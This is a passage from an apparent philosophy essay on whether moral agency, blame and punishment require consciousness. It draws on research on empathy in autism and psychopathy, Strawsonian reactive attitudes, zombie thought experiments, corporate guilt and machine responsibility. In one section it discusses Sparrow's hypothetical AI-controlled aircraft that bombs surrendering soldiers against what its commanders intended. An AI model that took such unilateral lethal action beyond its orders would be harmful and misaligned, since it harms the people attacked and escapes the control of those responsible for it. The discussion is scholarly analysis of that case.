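Another possibility is that the differences have less to do with autism than with alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* (2023) describes this theory. People with alexithymia might also score poorly on empathy questionnaires because they can't easily say what they feel.

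Tests of cognitive empathy have a different problem, which is that they may treat a mutual misunderstanding as a deficit in the autistic person. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) defends the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If a non-autistic man fails to see that his autistic colleague is upset, few people conclude that he has an empathy disorder.

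So Kennett was wrong to treat autistic people as a group without empathy, and Bollard was somewhat too confident that their affective empathy is largely intact. But the wide variation gives Kennett a way to restate her argument. If some autistic people have as little affective empathy as a typical psychopath and are still scrupulously honest and kind, they would be the counterexample she needs. To find out, researchers would have to identify the autistic people with the least affective empathy and study how they think and act morally, because comparing the averages of two groups can't settle the question.

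### Empathy in psychopaths

The claim about psychopaths also needs some qualification. Blair (2005) argued that they have trouble with a specific form of emotional empathy but not with cognitive empathy. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (2022) supports the point about cognitive empathy. Prisoners looked at photographs of people's eyes and said what those people were feeling, and prisoners with high psychopathy scores did as well as the rest.

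However, *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024) cites two recent meta-analyses that found psychopathic people have less of both kinds of empathy, with a slightly larger deficit in the affective kind. One reason for the disagreement may be how researchers measure empathy. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026), people with more psychopathic traits reported having less of both kinds. On a test of their actual responses to others, they showed less affective empathy but no less cognitive empathy. Perhaps some of them could read other people well enough when asked to, but seldom tried to in daily life.

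The link with affective empathy therefore seems real. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found the link was stronger for psychopathy than for narcissism or Machiavellianism. But in the 2026 study, the correlation on the performance test was about −0.35, so psychopathic traits accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in affective empathy. Much of this research also measures traits in the general population, and someone who scores fairly high on a questionnaire may be very different from a violent offender with a clinical diagnosis.

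### Telling moral rules from conventions

If affective empathy connects people with moral reasons, psychopaths should have trouble telling what makes an act morally wrong. The best-known test uses the difference between moral rules and conventions. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong.

In 1995 James Blair gave a test of this kind to patients in psychiatric hospitals who, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* (2022), belonged to the legal category of psychopathic disorder. They had trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart. Blair proposed that people who don't empathise with victims can't see that suffering is a reason against an act whatever the rules are. On his account, they would see hitting someone as wrong only because a rule forbids it, like parking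 on a double yellow line.

Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that if psychopaths think all rules are mere conventions, they should say that hitting is fine when someone in authority permits it. Instead, the psychopaths in the study tended to say that breaking any rule is wrong, whoever permits it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed so that the authorities would release them, but one could equally conclude that psychopaths regard all rules as moral. The sample was also small.

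Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove prisoners' incentive to seem reformed. They gave 109 prisoners a list of transgressions and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The prisoners had to say which, so they could gain nothing by condemning everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

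Levy thinks this change made it a different test. The prisoners had to predict which acts most people would consider wrong regardless of the rules, and an anthropologist can do that for a society whose morality she rejects. Telling the prisoners that half the acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, as one would expect if they were working out a pattern. Total psychopathy scores made no difference, but prisoners who scored high on the emotional items did worse.

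These are good reasons to doubt that the prisoners shared the views they identified, but they don't show that the prisoners rejected those views. Levy predicts that psychopaths will deny that some moral rules apply to them if they are asked the right questions and have no incentive to impress anyone. A study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) comes close to testing this. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found certain acts acceptable, and others whether society would. Psychopathic traits seemed to affect both people's own standards and their grasp of society's, so how well people know what others condemn probably doesn't fully explain their own standards.

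Results for younger offenders are similarly mixed. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010) compared 45 boys with high psychopathy scores, 31 with medium scores and 39 with low scores. All three groups were equally good at distinguishing moral rules from conventions under normal conditions, but the high scorers tended to find breaking either kind of rule more permissible. On Levy's account, the high scorers could not reliably use the idea that some acts stay wrong even when an authority permits them.

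The test itself is also open to criticism because it assumes that moral rules hold whatever any authority says, are especially serious and protect people's welfare. Levy notes that rules often have some of these features without the others. Boxers can give each other permission to punch, and pinching someone is probably less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour. Someone who believes that God decides what is right might fail the test without being amoral.

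### Larger studies of moral judgment

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of moral judgment with 4,376 participants. It left out the test of moral rules and conventions and used two others. In sacrificial dilemmas, people say whether they would kill one person to save several. In the other test, they rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife. A person who ranks staying out of prison highest gets a lower score than one who ranks the value of human life highest.

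Psychopathy correlated only weakly with unusual answers, at about 0.14 overall. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the overall figure may be too high. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) studied a further 191 students in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*. They found that some psychopathic traits went with slightly less principled reasons, but they found no consistent link with answers to the dilemmas.

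These results count against the popular idea that psychopaths have no notion of right and wrong. They are less informative about whether psychopaths understand why cruelty is wrong. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of unusual moral judgment, but a kind and thoughtful utilitarian would make the same choice. People can also learn which reasons sound principled without being moved by them.

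*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* makes a related criticism, that standard dilemmas test abstract principles rather than people's attitudes to distress. Its participants were asked separately about frightening people and injuring them, and psychopathic traits did affect their moral judgments. So a lack of feeling for others may affect judgment mainly where the wrong consists in how the victim feels. This fits the suggestion that a zombie would understand fraud better than cruelty, though the people in these studies, unlike a zombie, had feelings of their own to draw on.

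### Why psychopaths behave badly

Perhaps psychopaths know that what they do is wrong but don't care. Cima and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2010 after psychopathic offenders answered moral dilemmas much as other people did, according to Marshall and colleagues. Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who reviewed the mixed evidence in 2013, also see little reason to think that psychopaths can't make moral judgments. On this view, psychopaths are still moral agents, though bad ones, and other people can blame them. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* offers some support, because it reports that these traits change what people say they would do more than what they think is right. Affective empathy might then help people to be good without being necessary for moral agency.

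Paul Litton suggests instead that psychopaths are bad at governing themselves by reasons of any kind. They are impulsive, and as Bollard notes, they fail to set realistic goals or stick to them, which often harms them badly. Someone who can't keep to a plan for his own life may be no better at keeping to a moral principle. This explanation is consistent with Kennett's view, but it accounts for an impulsive robbery better than for a fraud that takes two years of patient work.

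We can't easily decide between these explanations by studying psychopaths, because the usual checklist includes both a lack of empathy and poor self-control. Anyone with a very high score is likely to have both. Ideally we would compare people with only one of these problems, such as cold people with excellent self-control and impulsive people who are easily moved by others' pain. Plenty of warm-hearted people lose their tempers and regret it, and they are certainly moral agents. To test the claim about empathy, we need to study the cold people with excellent self-control.

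David Shoemaker thinks that whether psychopaths are responsible depends on the kind of responsibility. Like Watson, he distinguishes attributability from accountability, and he adds answerability as a third kind. A psychopath's cruelty can be attributable to him, so we can reasonably call him cruel. He may also be answerable to some extent, if he can say why he thought the act worth doing. But Shoemaker denies that the psychopath is accountable in the sense that would make resentment fitting, because he can't take other people's interests seriously in the way accountability requires.

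This explains why people are often torn about psychopaths. It also means that affective empathy could be necessary for accountability but not for every kind of responsibility. Some psychopaths are not moral agents if moral agency requires full accountability, but they probably are if it only requires acting on one's own values and being able to defend them. We can't use the evidence to choose between these definitions.

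Levy also thinks that psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders, even if they know the rules. How much blame an act deserves depends partly on what the agent intended, and he argues that someone who doesn't properly appreciate distress can't intend the same kind of harm as someone who does. He adds that psychopaths are bad at mental time travel (remembering their own past and imagining their future from the inside). He concludes that they don't fully understand what a person is, and that when they hurt someone, their intention is more like an ordinary person's intention to hurt an animal.

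This argument might excuse too much. A psychopath who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man pays seems to understand well that his victim has a future and cares about it. The first part of the argument is also hard to reconcile with Levy's view that responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness. If a psychopath's grasp of distress is too poor for full blame, a zombie's might be too. Levy could reply that properly appreciating distress is a matter of having information and using it in the right way, but he would then need to say what information the psychopath is missing.

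### People who have never felt pain

Véliz says that moral agents need some sense of what pain is like. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied people born unable to feel bodily pain. These people rated the pain of imaginary painful situations much as others did, and they were just as ready to see pain in people's faces. But when they watched film clips of injuries in which the victim did not visibly or audibly react, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings and found the clips less unpleasant. Among the people who could not feel pain, those with more emotional empathy also judged other people's pain to be worse, but the comparison group showed no such connection.

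The results partly support both sides of the dispute between Véliz and Semler. People can evidently learn a great deal about pain from what others say and how they look. But having felt pain seems to help when those cues are missing, as when a stranger shuts his hand in a car door and makes no sound. A person who can't feel pain might underestimate such an injury, which gives them a reason to ask the stranger how badly it hurts. They could hardly ask for a moral reason unless they were already a moral agent.

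The findings are harder to apply to a being that has never felt anything unpleasant. People who can't feel a burn can still be lonely or afraid, and they may use these feelings to understand pain. The connection with emotional empathy suggests that some of them do something like this.

### Frontal lobe damage

In *Feeling for others*, Maibom asks what stops people from harming each other. She rejects the claim that people need empathy or sympathy to be motivated not to harm others, where sympathy is concern for someone and need not involve sharing their feeling. She thinks people with frontal lobe damage can have this motivation although they can feel neither.

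The evidence that brain damage removes these feelings altogether is not very strong. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* (2025), a meta-analysis that was not limited to frontal damage, found that people with brain injuries reported about 0.4 standard deviations less affective empathy than others, and similarly less concern. This gap is smaller than the average gap for autistic people in Fatima's analysis. A few individuals may have lost much more, and Maibom's argument depends on them.

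Even someone who loses all empathy in a car crash at thirty has had thirty years of using it to learn what hurts people and why they mind. They may go on acting well out of habits and convictions that they could not have formed without empathy. So these cases might show that adults can remain moral agents after losing empathy, but not that anyone could become one without it. Psychopaths are a better test of that, since their problems usually start early, but as we have seen, they have problems besides a lack of empathy.

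Maibom also has arguments that don't depend on brain damage. People feel obliged not to harm themselves, and they probably don't need to sympathise with themselves first. They also refrain from violence for reasons other than sympathy, such as fear of getting hurt or reluctance to add to a cycle of violence. The second reason is the better example, because Maibom accepts that pure self-interest can't give anyone a moral reason. A man who refuses to avenge his brother because the killing has to stop somewhere is acting for a moral reason, and he may feel no empathy for the man he spares. A follower of Hume would presumably reply that he feels empathy for the people who would die next.

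Maibom's last argument is about autonomy. If I refrain from hitting you only because your fear makes me feel bad, your feelings seem to be governing me, and I am not governing myself. She concludes that either empathy motivates us and we are not autonomous, or we are autonomous and don't need empathy. But a person can reflect on their empathy and be glad that it moves them. On the usual account of autonomy, they would then be governing themselves when they act on it.

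### Particular feelings and consciousness as such

Everyone in these studies is conscious, so we can only learn from them how important particular feelings are. Psychopaths get angry and bored, autistic people can be deeply upset by a friend's bad news, and people who can't feel pain can enjoy a meal. Suppose researchers found a woman with no affective empathy who was a model of fairness and took full responsibility for her mistakes. Her case would show that moral agency doesn't require affective empathy, but it might still require consciousness, since she might depend on other feelings, such as pride in being fair or disgust at cheating.

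If every moral agent must be capable of affective empathy, then every moral agent must be conscious, because affective empathy is a feeling. But evidence that people without affective empathy tend to behave badly would not show that every moral agent needs it. Human beings may need it to counteract other motives, such as greed and anger, and a being without those motives might manage without it. The studies make it reasonable to think that feelings for others help human beings to be moral, but they leave it uncertain whether any one of these feelings is indispensable.

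This uncertainty does not extend to moral status. If a prison dentist pulled out a psychopath's tooth without an anaesthetic because the man had never felt sorry for anyone, the dentist would wrong him as much as he would wrong any other patient. The man's pain is as bad as anyone's, and he has an interest in avoiding it whether or not he cares about the pain of others. For the same reason, Critical Neurodiversity is misleading when it describes Barnbaum's claim as excluding autistic people from the moral community. If the claim were true, other people would have to stop blaming autistic people but would owe them just as much as before.

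## Blame, guilt and the capacity to feel them

If psychopaths are not fully accountable because it makes no sense to resent them, responsibility must be closely tied to being someone others can sensibly resent. This idea goes back to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Resentment and guilt are normally feelings, so a being without experiences might be unable to take part in blame, either as the one blaming or as the one blamed, however well it reasoned.

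### Strawson on resentment

Strawson was writing about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events settle everything people do. Some philosophers feared that nobody would deserve blame if determinism were true. Others answered that blame and punishment would still be justified, because they would keep behaviour in check. Strawson thought this answer left out something vital, and he looked for it in people's everyday dealings with each other. People care a great deal about the attitudes others show towards them. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way.

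Resentment is a response to ill will or indifference towards oneself. Indignation is a similar response on someone else's behalf, and people feel guilt when they have shown too little regard for others. Strawson held that all three rest on the same demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill, and that anyone who has one will normally have the others.

People don't make this demand of everyone. They tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards a small child or someone with severe delusions, seeing them as someone to manage, treat or train. This attitude leaves room for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment or gratitude. Strawson says you can fight or negotiate with someone you see this way, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them. In the participant attitude, you can be hurt by the other person and hold it against them.

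Most of us can be objective about an ordinary adult for a while. For example, someone worn out by a brother's rages may start noting what sets them off. But Strawson thought nobody could stay objective about everyone, whatever they came to believe about determinism. Parents of young children shift between the two attitudes, and he compared their early scoldings to rehearsals.

Strawson says that people also tend to take the objective attitude towards someone wholly incapable of guilt and remorse, and to that extent no longer see him as a responsible agent. This suggests an argument for the consciousness requirement:

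1. Moral agents must be fitting targets of resentment and indignation.
2. Only a being capable of guilt is a fitting target of resentment and indignation.
3. Only a being with experiences is capable of guilt.
4. So moral agents must have experiences.

Strawson doesn't clearly commit himself to premise 3. He says people can accept that they deserve punishment without always having "remorseful pangs". A driver may calmly pay for a fence he knocked down. But that driver has felt guilty about other things, and the example leaves open whether a being that had never felt guilt could be capable of it.

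### Levy's argument from zombies

Levy's consciousness thesis requires only that people be aware of certain facts about what they are doing, and a zombie can have that kind of awareness. He points out that zombies can also deliberate, control their actions and do things that matter morally. Madva sets out his argument in five steps:

1. Zombies have no phenomenal consciousness.
2. Whatever humans can do, zombies can do too.
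3. Humans can do everything that moral responsibility takes.
4. So zombies can do everything that moral responsibility takes.
5. So moral responsibility does not take phenomenal consciousness.

Whether step 2 is true depends on whether feeling guilty counts as something humans can "do". If it does, step 2 is false, because zombies can't feel anything. If it doesn't, step 2 is true, but in step 3 Levy then assumes that responsibility never depends on what people can feel, which is the point in dispute. Madva locates the error in step 2, but he seems right on either reading that Levy begs the question.

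Levy can't easily reply that reactive attitudes have nothing to do with responsibility, because he has written elsewhere that the responsibility he is concerned with depends on whether such attitudes are appropriate. Madva infers that Levy would probably have to deny that people must feel these attitudes in order to have them. On that view, a zombie could resent you by judging that you had treated it with contempt, withdrawing its goodwill and demanding an apology. Madva also suspects that Levy had the wrong experiences in mind. Levy explains phenomenal consciousness with examples such as the taste of wine and the redness of a tomato, which have little to do with responsibility. The sting of blame is a more promising candidate for an experience that matters to responsibility.

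### Dishing it out and taking it

Madva argues that zombies could neither receive blame nor give it. Suppose a zombie returns your lost wallet and you tell it that you are proud of it. You might say this to encourage it to return the next wallet it finds. But Madva thinks you could not praise it wholeheartedly if you were certain it could take no pleasure in your praise, and he can't see how it could deserve praise. Like Himma, he finds it just as odd to scold a being that can't feel ashamed.

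A zombie that shouts that it will never forgive you feels no rage. Madva admits that zombies would pick out blameworthy behaviour just as reliably as humans do, but he denies that this gives them the standing to blame anyone, because they don't really care whether others show them good or ill will. He finds it particularly repugnant to think that zombies could "dish it" when they can't "take it".

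It is hard to believe that a zombie could have a grievance of its own, but this may be because it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a zombie, which is a doubt about its moral status. Perhaps a zombie that insults you owes you an apology, even though you would not owe it one for insulting it. Madva would deny this, because he thinks that a member of the moral community must be able both to blame and to receive blame. A zombie might also speak up for somebody else, by telling a man that he was wrong to hit his son. If the man answered that a being without feelings has no right to criticise him, he would seem to be changing the subject.

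If someone conclusively proved that certain beings were zombies, Madva expects that in real life we would doubt the proof rather than accept it. But if we did accept it, he thinks we would and should take the objective attitude towards them. We might still praise and blame them to control their behaviour, or get caught up in their lives as we do with characters in novels, but we would no longer seriously resent them.

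The objective attitude does not suit zombies very well, however. Strawson says that you can't reason with someone if your attitude towards them is wholly objective, but you can reason with a zombie. If you show it that it has misread a contract, it will admit the mistake and pay you what it owes. An ordinary adult would do the same, but the zombie also feels no guilt, like Strawson's man without remorse, and it is unclear which resemblance should count for more.

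### Vera and Zed

Madva uses two cases to show that feelings make a difference to responsibility. In one, Vera functions exactly as other people do, but her moral feelings are inverted. Blame gives her the warm glow that other people get from praise, and praise stings. Thanking a friend feels to her like scolding him. Madva's intuition is that we should resent Vera less than other people when she does wrong and admire her more when she does right. If this is right, how praise and blame feel matters to responsibility, because Vera differs from other people only in these feelings.

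Even if we share this intuition, it doesn't follow that a being without feelings could not be responsible. Vera has plenty of feelings, and Madva says only that she is less responsible than other people. It is also unclear whether anyone could be like her. People generally seek what feels good, so we would expect her to provoke others. Madva concedes that her case may be hard to conceive, and he wonders how she could have developed into a moral agent.

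We can also feel sorry for Vera without thinking her less responsible. Every kind word hurts her, which is a reason to be gentle with her, and she may deserve extra admiration because doing right is harder for her. But suppose she cheats a colleague, knowing that it is wrong and able to stop herself. The pleasure she will feel when he confronts her hardly seems to excuse her, just as nobody blames an internet troll less for enjoying other people's outrage.

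Madva imagines Zed, an ordinary man who has bouts of "inzombia". During a bout he briefly has no experiences, but he goes on behaving like himself and would deny that anything was wrong. Afterwards he knows what happened but can't remember what any of it was like. If Zed told you, with tears in his eyes, how deeply sorry he was for something he did to you, and you later found out that he was having a bout at the time, Madva thinks you might feel cheated and want to have the conversation again. He doubts whether Zed would have apologised at all.

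This is a better case than Vera's, because it is easier to imagine and many people would probably react as Madva does. It suggests that people who want an apology partly want the other person to feel sorry. If Zed can't really apologise during a bout, then humans can do something that zombies can't.

But an apology may be a special case, because much of its point is to express a feeling. Suppose that during the same bout Zed tells your employer a secret of yours, after deciding that the favour he will get in return is worth it. You would probably still blame him after learning that he had felt nothing at the time. He is the reverse of Kenneth Parks, the sleepwalker, who may have had vivid experiences during the attack but did not know what he was doing.

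Madva could accept this. He thinks only that a responsible agent must be capable of feeling, and doubts that every responsible act must come with a particular feeling. Zed has the capacity to feel between bouts, so you can expect him to feel bad about the secret tomorrow, whereas a lifelong zombie never would. We therefore can't use Zed's case to decide whether a lifelong zombie could be responsible for giving away a secret.

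### Intuitions on both sides

Madva's further argument starts from a view that Levy accepts. Levy agrees with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio that people can't reason well without emotion, because emotional signals make a few options stand out. A zombie would have similar signals but would not feel them. Madva replies that search engines also narrow people's options, and nobody thinks they deserve gratitude for it. Even if responsible agents need something that does this job, having it may not be enough to make a being responsible. This is true, but search engines lack most of a zombie's other abilities, such as deliberating about whether to keep a promise.

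Madva admits that his own side rests on intuition too. Levy thinks feelings can't matter because they make no difference to what anyone can do, while a follower of Strawson thinks they must make a difference because they obviously matter. Neither has an argument that the other must accept. Levy had hoped to avoid this kind of stalemate by working out general conditions of responsibility and applying them almost mechanically to hard cases such as sleepwalking. Madva's wider aim is to show that nobody can avoid it, since Levy's general conditions also depend on disputed intuitions.

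Madva suggests that this conclusion is in Strawson's spirit, because Strawson thought that people could assess their moral practices only from the inside. But nobody has any practice of dealing with zombies. People learned to blame each other in communities where the ability to reason and the ability to feel nearly always go together. Their intuitions may therefore be a poor guide to beings that have one ability without the other, even though most people in surveys seem to agree with Madva.

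### Blaming machines

Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, explains why blame seems pointless if its target can't feel it. He writes about machines such as care robots, but his argument applies equally to zombies. On his account, a being is responsible only if it could in principle be appropriate to blame it, and anyone who blames a person at least wants that person to feel remorse. Suppose you blame a woman for something she did, and she calmly replies that you have good reason to be angry and that she will do better, but that she feels nothing. Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, when you could simply have told her why the act was wrong. If she had done something evil, you would stay angry and want her to feel worse.

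The example suggests that people usually want more from blame than a promise to improve, but it doesn't show that the woman was not responsible. You might well conclude that she did wrong, owes you something for it and is also rather cold. People also blame the dead, who can't feel remorse. Bernáth replies that someone could have blamed them appropriately while they were alive, but this doesn't explain what people are trying to do when they blame them now. Perhaps they want to correct the record, and they could want to do the same with a zombie.

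Bernáth also argues, much as Véliz does, that a care robot without experiences would have no idea why it should follow the rules of good care. He thinks anyone who still believes that such machines could be responsible needs a powerful argument. The one he finds most often, which he calls the Extension Argument, comes mainly from Daniel Dennett and Jaap Hage:

1. Highly developed machines without consciousness do not differ from adult humans in any way that matters in itself to responsibility.
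2. If so, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by looking at the consequences of doing so.
3. We could find out that holding such machines responsible has good consequences overall.
4. If holding a certain kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, beings of that kind are responsible.
5. So it could turn out that such machines are responsible.

Hage supports premise 1 by saying that physical causes are enough to explain what people do, so their experiences don't affect their behaviour. Premises 2 and 4 rest on Dennett's view that people hold each other responsible because doing so improves how they behave.

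Bernáth objects that these lines of support don't fit together. Hage uses science to set aside the common conviction that experience matters to responsibility, but premises 2 and 4 depend on moral convictions that are far less common. When people ask who was responsible for a fire, they want to know what happened before it started, not what good it would do to blame someone. Bernáth also argues that, from a purely scientific point of view, there is no more evidence that experiences exist than that they cause anything. If this lack of evidence showed that experiences had no effects, it would also show that experiences didn't exist. There would then be no pleasure or suffering to make consequences good or bad. He adds that nobody could reliably predict the overall effects of holding machines responsible, since philosophers can't even agree on whether blaming humans does more good than harm.

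These are good objections to the Extension Argument, but they mostly don't affect Levy's argument, which depends only on the claim that a zombie would meet whatever conditions for responsibility humans meet. Levy doesn't need to say that experiences have no effects, or that a being is responsible whenever it is useful to blame it.

Bernáth suggests that his opponents would do better to use Strawson's theory. If people spontaneously came to blame machines as they blame each other, perhaps this practice would be enough to make the machines responsible. Madva uses Strawson to exclude beings without feelings, so the theory seems able to support either side. Which side it supports depends largely on whether responsibility is determined by the practice of blaming or by the feelings that normally go with it. Bernáth warns that the strategy might still fail, because people may be unable to blame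 a machine seriously unless they think it is conscious. But people already seem to blame corporations, and few think that a corporation has experiences of its own.

### Blaming BP

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico over the following months. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, recalls that everyone in New Orleans was angry with BP but struggled to find a target for their anger. Many people boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold the stations years earlier, so the boycott mostly hurt small businesses. Shoemaker sees a paradox here, because corporations seem able to deserve blame but don't seem to be the kind of thing anyone can properly be angry with.

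Companies seem able to deserve blame because they can make decisions that are not simply those of their members. Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how. Suppose a company will reopen a plant only if the valves are sound, the staff are trained and the river is safe. Each of its three directors doubts a different condition. If they vote directly on whether to reopen, they will all vote no. If they vote on the conditions one by one, each passes by two votes to one, and the company reopens the plant against the judgment of every director. Pettit thinks companies are under pressure to decide in the second way, because otherwise their decisions won't fit with the positions they have already taken. If the plant then poisons the river, perhaps the company deserves the blame even though no director does.

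Michael McKenna follows Strawson in thinking that people who blame someone are trying to communicate with them, and he compares blame to a conversation. To take part in it, you must understand what someone who resents you is demanding, and he thinks you can do that only if you can feel resentment yourself. He is extremely sceptical that a corporation, as distinct from the people in it, could do this. He allows that a corporation can do wrong and that others can make it pay for the damage, but he thinks people can properly be angry only with individuals.

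Shoemaker's solution is to distinguish kinds of responsibility, as he does for psychopaths, so that a corporation can be blameworthy without being an appropriate target for anger. If he is right, the argument from Strawson's theory would not show that zombies lack every kind of responsibility.

### A company with commitments

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue that corporations can do more than McKenna allows. Their example is Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer that wants to make a profit and protect the environment. These commitments are the company's own. The directors reason from them when they vote, whatever they care about in private, and the staff carry out policies they may dislike. Acme also changes its plans when they fail and settles conflicts among its aims. Björnsson and Hess conclude that it has states that function like beliefs, desires and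 intentions. Acme can act only if its members do, but this no more excuses it than a person is excused because she can act only if parts of her brain are active.

In other work, Hess argues that such a company could be a moral agent even by Kant's standards, without being conscious. Kantians ask whether an agent can act on principles that everyone could act on, adopt those principles for itself, and follow them out of respect for morality instead of for gain. Acme might refuse to dump its waste because it could not accept every company doing the same. It could adopt this policy for itself after proper deliberation and keep to it even when that loses it money.

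Respect is the hardest of these for a company without experiences. Kant described respect for the moral law as a feeling that reason produces. Madva notes that Kant also thought a being needs certain moral feelings to be open to the moral law at all. A defender of Hess could say that what matters about respect is that it moves an agent to do something because it is right, and that a company's policies can do that. This seems a reasonable way to develop Kant's view, but a strict Kantian might not accept it.

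### Guilt without feeling

Guilt seems to be a feeling by definition. Björnsson and Hess therefore don't insist that corporations literally have guilt. They claim that corporations can have its "moral equivalent", by which they mean a state with every aspect of guilt that moral agency requires. Suppose a competitor called B-Corp publicly accuses Acme of polluting a river, and Acme's first investigation suggests that the accusation is true. Acme's reaction resembles a guilty person's in several ways:

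| A guilty person | Acme |
|---|---|
| believes that they are to blame | The board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. |
| dwells on what they did and is angry with themselves | Acme reprimands the managers behind the new production line and hires a consultant to find out what went wrong. |
| becomes submissive | Acme is excessively cooperative about other environmental matters. |
| makes amends | Acme gives money to causes connected with the river and starts preparing to clean it up. |
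| changes their ways | Employees take more care, and this gradually becomes normal practice. |

Acme could do all this even if every employee privately believed that the company had done nothing wrong. Later in the story, Acme finds out that B-Corp caused the pollution itself. Acme takes back its apologies, publishes the evidence and considers how to retaliate, and the proposals get harsher the longer B-Corp denies everything. Björnsson and Hess regard this as the equivalent of indignation.

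Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme may apologise because its policy is to do so whenever it causes harm, even when this puts it at some disadvantage, and not only to protect its image, as a cynic would say. The policy may have begun as public relations, but they point out that people's readiness to take responsibility may also have developed partly because it was useful to them, which doesn't make an individual's apology insincere.

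The objection that guilt has to hurt is harder to answer. If you are angry with someone who has wronged you, you may want them to be pained by what they did. Björnsson and Hess reply that an agent can be a fitting target of indignation without feeling pain, as long as its guilt motivates it in the right way. They also say that guilt would make Acme's new values clash with its old habits, and that this kind of internal conflict, which Acme wants to avoid, could satisfy people's anger as well as pain could. This is hard to believe. A reorganisation may be disruptive and unwelcome, but if you knew that nobody in the company minded it, you would probably not feel that Acme had suffered.

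Björnsson and Hess argue that if a company can have its own equivalents of beliefs and desires, it can have an equivalent of guilt for the same reasons. They acknowledge that some readers will find corporate guilt so implausible that they conclude companies can't have beliefs and desires either.

### Whose feelings?

Acme's employees do have feelings, which makes it hard to tell what the example shows about consciousness. Acme can stay alert to moral problems by hiring people with a good practical understanding of guilt and responsibility, which they presumably have partly because they have felt guilty themselves. A critic can therefore say that the company gets its moral sense from them. Bernáth finds it intuitively plausible that a group can be responsible only if its members are conscious. Madva thinks that a group made up entirely of zombies could not be responsible in the way ordinary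 groups are.

Björnsson and Hess answer the related objection that people who blame a company are really blaming its chief executive or its board. They say that when you blame a person, your blame has to register in particular parts of her mind, but you don't conclude that those parts are responsible and she isn't. They add that a company and its executives can share responsibility, as two people can when one hires the other to do something.

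This may show that Acme is responsible in its own right, but it doesn't show that Acme could be responsible if nobody in it had ever felt anything. A choir can sing a chord that no member could sing alone, but it still needs members who can sing. Companies like Acme are not clear examples of moral agency without consciousness. At most they show that one agent can deserve the blame while others have the feelings.

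To test the stronger claim, we would have to imagine that zombies have replaced all of Acme's staff and vote, apologise and clean up the river exactly as before. Björnsson and Hess think feelings have nothing left to contribute, so they should say that this company is as responsible as the original. Madva would disagree, and people who are unsure about one zombie will probably find a whole company of them no easier to judge.

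## Does being punishable require the capacity to suffer?

Suppose a court convicts a company made up entirely of zombies of poisoning a river. It can fine the company and send the directors to prison, but nobody will feel any worse for it. If this means that the court has not really punished anyone, perhaps there was nobody to hold responsible in the first place. The argument goes roughly like this:

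1. A moral agent must be able to deserve punishment.
2. Punishment is suffering or hardship that someone imposes for a wrong, so a being can deserve it only if it can suffer or undergo hardship.
3. Only a sentient being can suffer or undergo hardship.
4. So moral agents must be sentient.

Like Véliz's argument about moral reasons, this would exclude Vulcans as well as zombies.

### A weapon that commits a war crime

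Sparrow, in *Killer robots* (2007), uses an argument of this kind against autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow doubts that anyone would be responsible for what the aircraft did. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it may make choices they could not predict. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer gave the aircraft its orders, but these did not determine whom it attacked.

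Sparrow thinks that the aircraft, like anyone else, can be morally responsible for a crime only if we can at least imagine punishing it. We don't have to be able to do it in practice, since a murderer who escapes is still guilty. Locking the aircraft up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it might satisfy our desire for revenge, but Sparrow denies that any of these would be punishment unless the aircraft suffered in a way that could move us. If we found out later that a different aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the one we punished.

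Sparrow assumes that the most plausible theories of punishment require suffering, though he allows in a note that theories based on education and rehabilitation may not. His argument therefore depends on what punishment is and what it is for.

### What theories of punishment require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) says that whoever punishes an offender must intend the treatment to be burdensome and to condemn the crime. It does not define punishment as pain. The condemnation distinguishes punishment from a parking ticket, which is burdensome but need not condemn anyone.

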